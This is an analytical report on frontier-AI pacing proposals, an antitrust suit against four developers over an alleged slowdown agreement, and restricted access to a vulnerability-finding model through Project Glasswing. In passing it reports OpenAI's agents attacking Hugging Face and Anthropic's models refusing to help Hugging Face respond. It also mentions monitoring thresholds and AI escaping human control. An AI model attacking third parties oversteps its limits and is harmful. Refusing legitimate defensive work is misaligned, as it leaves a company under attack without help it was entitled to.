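Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It has also postponed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model follows its developers' intentions). Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

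The training delay may matter less than it sounds, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. In Lifland's model, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It proposes limiting how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*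 (2026).

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. OpenAI will publish its own figures, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity differently, so they would need to agree on a test before setting a common threshold.

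Published figures would help rivals check that nobody was racing ahead. Rivals could also use them to judge how much pressure they were under to release something better. Publishing the figures is still safer than exchanging them privately, because customers can use them too.

OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". It wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But its post sets no numerical threshold or timetable and does not say who would enforce the standards. Amodei left largely the same gaps in September. He has since proposed to fill them through Congress, while OpenAI has left the government's role open.

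### Who gains from a slowdown

Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. The second essay followed 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check when training starts.

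The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal liability. The effect on competitors is less clear. Amodei notes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a leader's advantage. The rule would therefore be an odd choice for a leader that only wants to protect its position. However, it might preserve the gap if a follower also had to wait each time it caught up.

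The definition of a frontier model also determines which companies the rules would cover. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that Anthropic's sample legislation set the threshold at 10^25 computing operations, whereas current frontier models use about 10^27. On those figures, the rules would apply to companies that train models with one-hundredth of the computation the leaders use. Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. A higher threshold would make that claim easier to accept.

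Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to the leading companies writing them. His complaint applies most directly to the planned standards body. The companies can answer that they first asked for federal oversight, and Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But a law with public hearings and a responsible agency would address Gomez's complaint better than a private body, even a well-intentioned one. The economist Alex Tabarrok defends Amodei by arguing that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the public is watching this debate.

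### China and the White House

American rules would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is enough for a six-week delay but not for the extra year or two he hoped for in September. A slowdown that long would require either China's cooperation or a wider lead. Amodei proposes seeking cooperation while keeping the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips.

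Those two aims may conflict. After the first essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", Hot Air reports, and the state-run *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Lifland's group instead concludes from the short lead that the United States should pause AI research early, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed, American developers would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

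President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September and ruled out a slowdown. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of human extinction irresponsible and unscientific. Trump has since backed the voluntary accord, but a mandatory limit on the pace of development would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. That may help a bill get a hearing, but Trump could still veto it.

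### Whether pacing is enough

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would be enough for AI to escape human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

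Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes developers can build AI safely and that its medical and scientific benefits are large, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. Lifland's group doubts that a year or two of extra research would be enough to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

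The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long the safety research will take. A waiting period and some voluntary delays may be enough if it takes a few months. If it takes many years, developers would have to give up far more revenue than Anthropic has given up by waiting 14 days, and each would want much stronger assurance that the others were doing the same.

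## The consumers' lawsuit against four developers

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They claim that the four developers broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly.

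### The complaint and the first ruling

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the proposed class may cover anyone who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or a Google AI plan. The plaintiffs want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction (a court order that would presumably end the alleged agreement).

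The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Chris Lehane's remarks three days later about the private talks as the confirmation.

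The plaintiffs date the start of the coordination to July, when employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is a weak starting point, because an employee's signature doesn't commit a company unless the employee had authority to do so.

Both sides think AI is dangerous. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. The plaintiffs call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

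SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and invoked arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a lawsuit. The subscribers opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). The judge refused to separate the claims, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November.

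If subscribers had to arbitrate individually, a case like this might not be worth bringing. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court held merchants to a contract that allowed only individual arbitration. Proving the antitrust claim would have cost each merchant at least several hundred thousand dollars, and none could have recovered more than about $38,500. A subscriber who pays $20 a month has far less at stake.

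SpaceXAI has another reason to want out of the lawsuit. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole loss, so SpaceXAI could owe damages to customers of the other developers who have never used Grok. Under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981), a defendant that pays more than its share cannot make the others contribute.

By early December, the press had not reported an answer to the complaint, a motion to dismiss it, or a ruling on arbitration or the merits. Levine noted on 3 October that the court had not certified a class, and no later report mentioned certification.

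### Can public statements make an agreement?

The complaint must first meet the standard of *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, in which telephone and internet subscribers claimed that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must state enough facts to make an agreement plausible. Parallel conduct was not enough, because each company had its own reasons not to expand.

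Those plaintiffs also cited a public statement by the chief executive of one phone company, Qwest, who had told a newspaper that entering a rival's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The majority looked at his other published remarks, in which he said that entry made no economic sense, and did not infer a conspiracy. The AI developers can likewise ask the judge to read their essays and posts in full, including the passages about government support.

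The subscribers in *Buist* have stronger evidence. Amodei addressed his rivals directly and proposed a joint limit, their leaders replied within hours, and three of the four companies were already in private talks.

An agreement does not have to be secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients. He asked them to require cheaper cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for their films and to stop showing those films in double features. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the plan depended on joint action and then took part in it. An open letter to rival developers could work the same way, but the distributors had changed their terms in response, so the subscribers would need to show what the developers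 did after 12 September.

In 1990, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the court hearing *Buist*, let several states take oil companies to trial partly because the companies had publicly announced their price changes. The judges thought the announcements served little purpose except to make coordination easier. Amodei's essay had another obvious purpose, to persuade the public and the government.

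In 2016, a federal judge refused to dismiss a similar suit against four airlines. Their executives had praised "capacity discipline", meaning slow growth in the number of seats, in public remarks to investors. Two of the airlines later settled for a total of $60 million.

The other case began in October 2008, when AirTran's chief executive told investors that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag and would strongly consider doing so if Delta did. Delta announced a fee within two weeks, and AirTran soon followed. The judge let the plaintiffs' claim proceed, but after they had seen the airlines' internal documents, he ruled for the airlines without a trial because the evidence was too consistent with independent decisions. An appeals court agreed.

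AirTran's statement resembles a developer's offer to slow down if its rivals do. The AirTran case suggests that *Buist* could survive a motion to dismiss and still fail later. But surviving the motion would matter a great deal, because the subscribers could then demand records of the private talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The harder question is what the developers agreed to. The Supreme Court has described an unlawful agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Altman clearly committed to admitting outside evaluators, but evaluators do not by themselves slow anything down. When he said that "we need to pace the frontier", he endorsed a goal, and Amodei's proposal contained no rate or end date for anyone to accept. The plaintiffs can reply that conspirators rarely settle every detail. If Alder said that all developers should raise their prices and Birch publicly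 agreed, a court would not excuse them for leaving out the amount. But "pacing" is more ambiguous than raising prices, because it could mean joint limits, common tests, or each company being more careful on its own.

On the public record, the claim against Anthropic and OpenAI is the strongest. Google took part in the talks, but Demis Hassabis expressed only general support for Amodei's call. The claim against SpaceXAI is the weakest because press accounts do not include the company in the talks, and there is little other evidence beyond Elon Musk's endorsement.

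The plaintiffs also emphasize Amodei's remark that some coordination might need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Stan, the complaint presents this sequence as evidence that the companies understood the risk and went ahead anyway. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company that says it needs permission for something has probably not done it yet. Altman's full sentence was about beginning "the work of providing this confidence" in AI safety, and he may have thought that this work was lawful.

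The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under its own statute without proving that anyone accepted it. In 2010, it acted against the truck-rental company U-Haul, whose chairman had used a call with investors to urge a competitor to raise its prices. Private plaintiffs cannot use that statute, so the subscribers still have to prove that Amodei's rivals accepted his invitation.

### Is slower improvement an output restriction?

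Because the developers have not agreed to sell fewer subscriptions, the subscribers must argue that a better model is a form of output, and that customers get less than competition would have given them when a model arrives later or improves less. Holland & Knight accept that a court could take this view, since they define an output restriction as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production.

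There is some precedent for treating quality this way. During a shortage of durum wheat in the early 1960s, American macaroni makers agreed on a recipe that was half durum and half cheaper wheat. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against them in 1965. The court condemned the agreement mainly because it held down the price of durum, so the case is only partly about quality. It also suggests that chip sellers could bring a different claim against a joint limit on computing power, because their largest customers would have agreed to buy less.

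The developers have a good reply if the court measures output in the ordinary way. A company that uses less computing power for training has more left to serve its customers. Suppose Alder uses half of its chips for research and half for customers, and a pacing agreement cuts the research share to 30 per cent. Alder could then serve 40 per cent more requests with its existing models, but customers would wait longer for new ones. That trade-off would give a judge grounds to examine the agreement's actual effects under the rule of reason.

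The subscribers would then have to define a market. A narrow one, such as paid subscriptions to the most capable chatbots, would make the four defendants look dominant. The defendants would want to include Meta, smaller developers and the Chinese companies that give their models away. But competition strong enough to protect subscribers could also undermine a slowdown, so this defense would weaken the defendants' argument that the agreement would make the world safer.

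### What the subscribers have lost

A private plaintiff can recover treble damages only for an injury to "business or property". In *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979), the Supreme Court confirmed that a consumer who overpays has suffered such an injury. The *Buist* plaintiffs claim that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

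The plaintiffs sued when there had been little time for that loss to occur. If the agreement dates from 12 September, it was six days old, too recent for any developer to have noticeably delayed a model because of it. If it dates from July, the plaintiffs would still have to separate any agreed delay from the pause that OpenAI had its own reasons to make after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Later events help both sides. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which is hard to reconcile with a successful agreement to hold models back. Anthropic postponed a training stage and paused the general release of new frontier models, which may give its subscribers an actual delay to cite. But Anthropic presents those steps as its own decisions, and the subscribers would have to prove that it would have moved faster without the agreement.

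Suppose, for example, that a subscriber pays Alder $20 a month. Without the agreement, Alder would have released a better model in January, worth $6 more a month to the subscriber, and raised the monthly price by $2. The agreement postpones the release to April, so the subscriber loses $4 a month for three months, or $12, and could recover $36 after trebling. If Alder would have needed one of those months anyway to fix a fault, the loss falls to $8 and the award to $24.

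The real calculation would be much harder, because subscribers value improvements differently. A programmer might gain $50 a month from a better model, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might gain nothing. That is a problem for a class action, because the plaintiffs must prove most of their case with evidence common to the whole class. Harm from higher prices would be easier to prove. For example, if competition from a better rival would have forced Alder to charge $17, every subscriber on the $20 plan has lost $3 a month.

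Eleven ChatGPT users took the price approach in *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), alleging that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's supply of computing power inflated the price they paid per token (the unit of text by which developers often charge). Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a California federal judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. That case concerned a supplier and its customer, so the dismissal is weak evidence of how a court will treat an alleged agreement between rivals.

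An injunction requires less proof than damages do, because a plaintiff can ask a court to stop a violation that only threatens a loss. If the subscribers can prove an agreement, an order against it is a more realistic early result than a large payment.

### Three safety arguments that failed

If the subscribers prove an agreement to slow down, the developers will want to argue that it protects the public. The Supreme Court has rejected this kind of argument several times.

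In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, resulting in dangerous buildings and bridges. The trial court did not decide whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not have to, because Congress had already decided that competition leads to better products as well as lower prices. The Court called the association's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

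The Court also noted that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the statute in effect. This reasoning is a serious problem for AI developers. Arguing that AI can harm people who never bought it would not clearly set their case apart, because a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) concerned dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which used them to decide whether a treatment was necessary. The dentists said that insurers who looked only at X-rays would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court declined to use the per se rule but still ruled against the dentists. They had withheld a service that customers wanted, and they could not justify this by claiming that customers would make dangerous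 choices with the information.

The dentists had also argued that state law forbade the insurers' practice. The Court replied that the illegality of a practice does not by itself justify collusion among rivals to stop it. So a law against releasing unsafe models would not justify a private agreement between Alder and Birch to enforce it.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) arose from a boycott by about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused new appointments to defend poor people accused of crimes until the city raised their fees. The lawyers earned $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, and they argued that such low pay led to poor representation. The city gave in after about two weeks. The Court accepted that the cause might be good, but it condemned the boycott under the per se rule. In *Alston* (2021), the Court cited these cases when it refused to make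 an exception for restraints that serve "uniquely important social objectives".

The developers can point out that the lawyers wanted higher fees and that the engineers' ban protected their fees on simple jobs as well as dangerous ones. A pause that starts only after a failed safety test is much narrower, and developers lose sales while it lasts. But they also save money by not having to outspend one another on the next model, so a court would not assume that their motives were purely public-spirited.

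No court has had to decide whether these precedents apply when the alleged danger is a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei fears. A judge might look for a way around them if the evidence were strong enough. But the usual answer would be that only Congress can make an exception.

### Safer products and common standards

The developers do better if they argue that safety benefits their customers. Suppose a bank would pay $40 per employee for a model that it knew would keep its data secure, and $10 for a model that might leak the data. The bank cannot tell the two apart and thinks they are equally likely, so it will pay at most $25. If the secure model costs $30 to supply, its developer cannot sell it to the bank at a profit. A trustworthy certificate would let the bank buy the secure model for between $30 and $40. The certificate would increase trade, a benefit that competition law recognises.

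This argument supports a common test much more than it supports a joint speed limit. Once the bank can identify the secure model, it can choose for itself, so developers don't need to delay the other models for its benefit.

*United States v. Brown University* (1993) is more helpful to the developers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Ivy League universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted by more than one of them. A trial judge ruled the arrangement unlawful after a brief review, but an appeals court sent the case back because the judge should have considered whether the arrangement gave poorer students more choice and improved the education offered. Developers could similarly argue that a slowdown would produce models that more people could safely use. But the ruling does not bind the court in California, and *Alston* has since made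 it harder to rely on benefits outside the market.

Courts usually judge joint safety standards under the rule of reason, but such standards can still break the law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private fire-safety association considered permitting plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, in its model electrical code. Steel companies feared the competition and recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. The companies maintained that they were concerned about safety, but a jury awarded a maker of plastic conduit $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the companies' liability. The Court said that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. The body planned by Anthropic, OpenAI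 and Google would need such a procedure.

Holland & Knight describes a checkpoint that combines a standard with a limit. If a model can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer must obtain safety certificates before developing or deploying it further. A court would probably be more sympathetic to this checkpoint than to a fixed delay, because a developer that does the safety work can continue.

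### Asking the government for a slowdown

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may campaign together for a law that restricts competition without violating antitrust law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign against truckers, partly through groups that only appeared to be independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid the campaign, even if its purpose was to damage a competitor. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court extended the same protection to large coal companies and a union that had asked the Labor Department for a minimum wage that small mines would struggle to pay.

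Developers may therefore ask Congress together for a speed limit, even one that would favor them over smaller rivals. The *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to requests to Congress, the White House or federal agencies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), so the lawsuit does not threaten Amodei's call for legislation in November.

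His September essay is harder to classify because it addressed both the government and his competitors. The request for government help is protected, but a private agreement reached in the meantime would not be. The Washington lawyers also wanted the government to act, but the Court condemned their boycott because they restrained trade themselves to put pressure on the city. Developers that jointly withheld their models until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position. A jury could still see the essay even if it is protected, because the Court said in *Pennington* that a trial judge may admit evidence of protected lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct.

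On 12 November, nonprofit groups made the opposite demand, suing the same four companies and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that the groups argue the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict. The nonprofits can therefore cite an executive's public warning as a reason to stop development, while the consumers can cite it as evidence of an unlawful plan to slow development. If the nonprofits won, a court order would give all five companies a reason to stop without an agreement among them. A joint settlement with the same terms would be riskier, because the companies would be agreeing with their rivals on how fast to develop AI.

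## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Both lawsuits concern how fast developers build new models. Access terms can also restrict competition, because a developer decides who may use a finished model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to put Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations that would use it to repair important software.

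### Members, permitted uses and price

The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The Pentagon was among the early members, according to Tech Brew.

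Google competes directly with Anthropic. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, while a stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. All three companies also offer Mythos Preview to members through their cloud services. OpenAI was not a launch partner.

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations and gave a more specific idea of whom it wanted. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Choosing organisations by the number of people at risk makes sense for security, but it favours companies with the most customers.

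Members may use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. This includes penetration testing, in which a company simulates an attack on itself. Members agreed to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised to publish its findings within 90 days.

The members' contracts also contained confidentiality terms, which the members had asked for, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May, Anthropic relaxed the terms so that members could share their findings with other companies, governments and the public.

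Anthropic covered the early costs with up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A job with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,750.

### The head start for defenders

Within weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

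If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would have started searching for flaws on the same day, but defenders need longer to act on what they find. Suppose either side needs 10 days to find a certain flaw, and an attacker can exploit it immediately. The software's maker needs another 14 days to write a repair, which is about Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and users take 30 days to install it. Attackers could then exploit the flaw from day 10 to day 54. If the maker gets the model 60 days before attackers do, users will have installed the repair before any attacker starts to look.

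*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Security specialists, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

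Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. This backlog is a good reason to limit access to a model that would help strangers find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, but a weak reason to exclude a company whose own engineers could use the model to repair its code.

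The head start would be temporary. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

### The case against Glasswing

In April, ProMarket, a University of Chicago site on competition policy, published Madhavi Singh's *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’*. Singh argues that Glasswing risks breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act because its members can secure their products before their competitors can. This would leave the excluded companies' products easier to attack than members' products when a similar model becomes public.

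Singh gives the example of Google, which could repair its browser while smaller rivals waited. This is a poor example, because Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in a single version. Her point about security companies is stronger, because they sell flaw-finding among other services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were members while many smaller firms were not.

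She also objects that some of the world's most powerful companies were exchanging technical information in private, which could lead them to align their behavior in the market. As with safety findings, the risk depends on what the companies share. A description of a software flaw reveals little about prices, but a repair date may reveal when a member's next product goes on sale.

The original confidentiality terms made the programme more exclusive, because outsiders could not learn from the members' methods. The terms also had a legitimate purpose, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Anthropic changed the terms in May, which addressed much of the objection, and later offered its partners' scanning tools to qualifying customers outside the programme.

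Finally, Singh argues that developers may exaggerate danger to justify keeping a product scarce. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, but its release did not lead to the large-scale harm the company feared. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

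This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about exclusion, because excluded companies have lost little if they can buy an equivalent model. They have lost more if Mythos is much better than the models already on sale, but then the danger is also more credible. The independent checks of Mythos's findings suggest that the danger was real, although they do not show how long Anthropic needed to restrict the model.

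### Group boycotts and a seller's choice of customers

Singh suggests that a court could treat Glasswing as a concerted refusal to deal, also called a group boycott. The U.S. Supreme Court explained which boycotts fall under the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985).

Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops. Non-members could buy from it at the same prices, but members received a share of its profits as a rebate. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific, a shop that also sold wholesale, without giving it an explanation or a hearing. Pacific had received about $10,000 in rebates that year. It sued, and an appeals court held the expulsion illegal under the per se rule.

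The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It said that boycotts condemned under the per se rule usually cut competitors off from something they need to compete. The companies behind them often dominate the market and have no plausible argument that the boycott makes the market more efficient. A buying cooperative, by contrast, can help small shops compete with large ones, and it needs rules for its members. The Court would presume that an expulsion harmed competition only if the cooperative had market power or "exclusive access to an element essential to effective competition". The lack of a hearing did not change the test, because a fair procedure would not make an unlawful boycott lawful.

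Glasswing differs from the cooperative in a way that helps Anthropic. The shops voted on Pacific's membership, while Anthropic owns Mythos and, on the public record, decides for itself who gets access. Each Glasswing member's contract is a vertical agreement with a supplier.

In *NYNEX v. Discon*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1998) refused to apply the per se boycott rule to a phone company that had dropped one supplier in favour of another, because the rule covers only agreements among direct competitors. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Ruling Regarding Vertical Non-Price Restraints* (1999), the rule does not apply to such a choice even if the buyer has no procompetitive reason for it. A small security firm that Anthropic turned away would therefore have to win under the rule of reason.

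That would be difficult, because the firm would have to show harm to competition in its market as well as to itself, and the smallest version of Glasswing lasted only eight weeks. Anthropic could point to safer software as a benefit that customers value. The firm's best reply would be that Anthropic could have taken applications from everyone under published criteria, as it did for Mythos models from October. Anthropic would answer that in April it had neither the vetting system nor the safeguards to do so safely.

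Google's membership complicates this a little because Google and Anthropic are competitors, but giving a rival access to a model increases supply. The agreement would look much worse if Google had promised in return to restrict Gemini in the same way.

### When members help decide who gets in

Suppose a small security firm would pay Anthropic $1 million a year for Mythos and use it to win $5 million of business from an existing member. Anthropic would have a financial reason to admit the firm, and the member would have a reason to keep it out. Safety is a plausible explanation if Anthropic refuses the firm on its own, but if the members can refuse it, a court has to consider whether they are protecting their sales.

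The U.S. Supreme Court faced that situation in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The news agency's by-laws made it much harder for a newspaper to join if it competed with an existing member, and the Court held that the by-laws violated the Sherman Act. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), a small appliance shop claimed that a neighbouring department store had arranged for manufacturers and distributors to refuse to supply the shop. The Court would not excuse a boycott merely because its victim was one small merchant.

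If CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks agreed to ask Anthropic to refuse a smaller competitor, their agreement would be horizontal, even if Anthropic carried it out. The *Northwest* test would then matter a great deal. In April, when Anthropic claimed that Mythos was far ahead of any model on sale, a plaintiff could have argued that Mythos was essential for some security work. That argument became harder to make as rivals caught up. If one member made the request without consulting the others, the agreement would probably remain vertical under *NYNEX*.

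There is no public evidence that members voted on applicants. Anthropic said the June expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the wider security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Members may have advised on which systems most needed protection, or they may have proposed who should be admitted. Advice about systems carries little legal risk if Anthropic makes the decision. A plaintiff would look for messages in which members discussed their own competitors.

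### How access widened

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview and that security companies were "scrambling for access". The members Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also gained access.

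A week later, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, which passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. The US government then suspended access to both models under export controls. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Foreign members' access therefore depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic.

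Restrictions also affected defenders who used the public models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but the models refused. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face said it had to turn to a Chinese open-source model. The episode shows that refusals can harm a company under attack, but it also weakens the claim that a company cannot do security work without Mythos.

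From August, business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their code through Claude Security, Anthropic's security product, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. On 6 October, Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through its *Cyber Verification Program* and moved the Glasswing members into the program's highest tier.

The program's criteria are much more specific than April's. An established penetration-testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on basic applications in two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic reviews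 applications for the highest tier with the US government.

Published criteria do not determine whether an exclusion is lawful, but they make it easier to tell a safety decision from a favour to an existing customer. Approval normally covers a company's work on its own systems, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. Security firms cannot yet sell services or products that let customers query the model themselves. This still matters for competition because Anthropic decides which security companies may build products on Mythos, and its own Claude Security competes with some of them.

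The price has also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the job that would have cost $3,750 in April now costs $1,200.

### OpenAI's staged access to Astra

OpenAI adopted a similar policy. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, two months before Glasswing. It later became part of a larger project called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the same main reason as Anthropic, to equip trusted defenders before attackers have similar tools.

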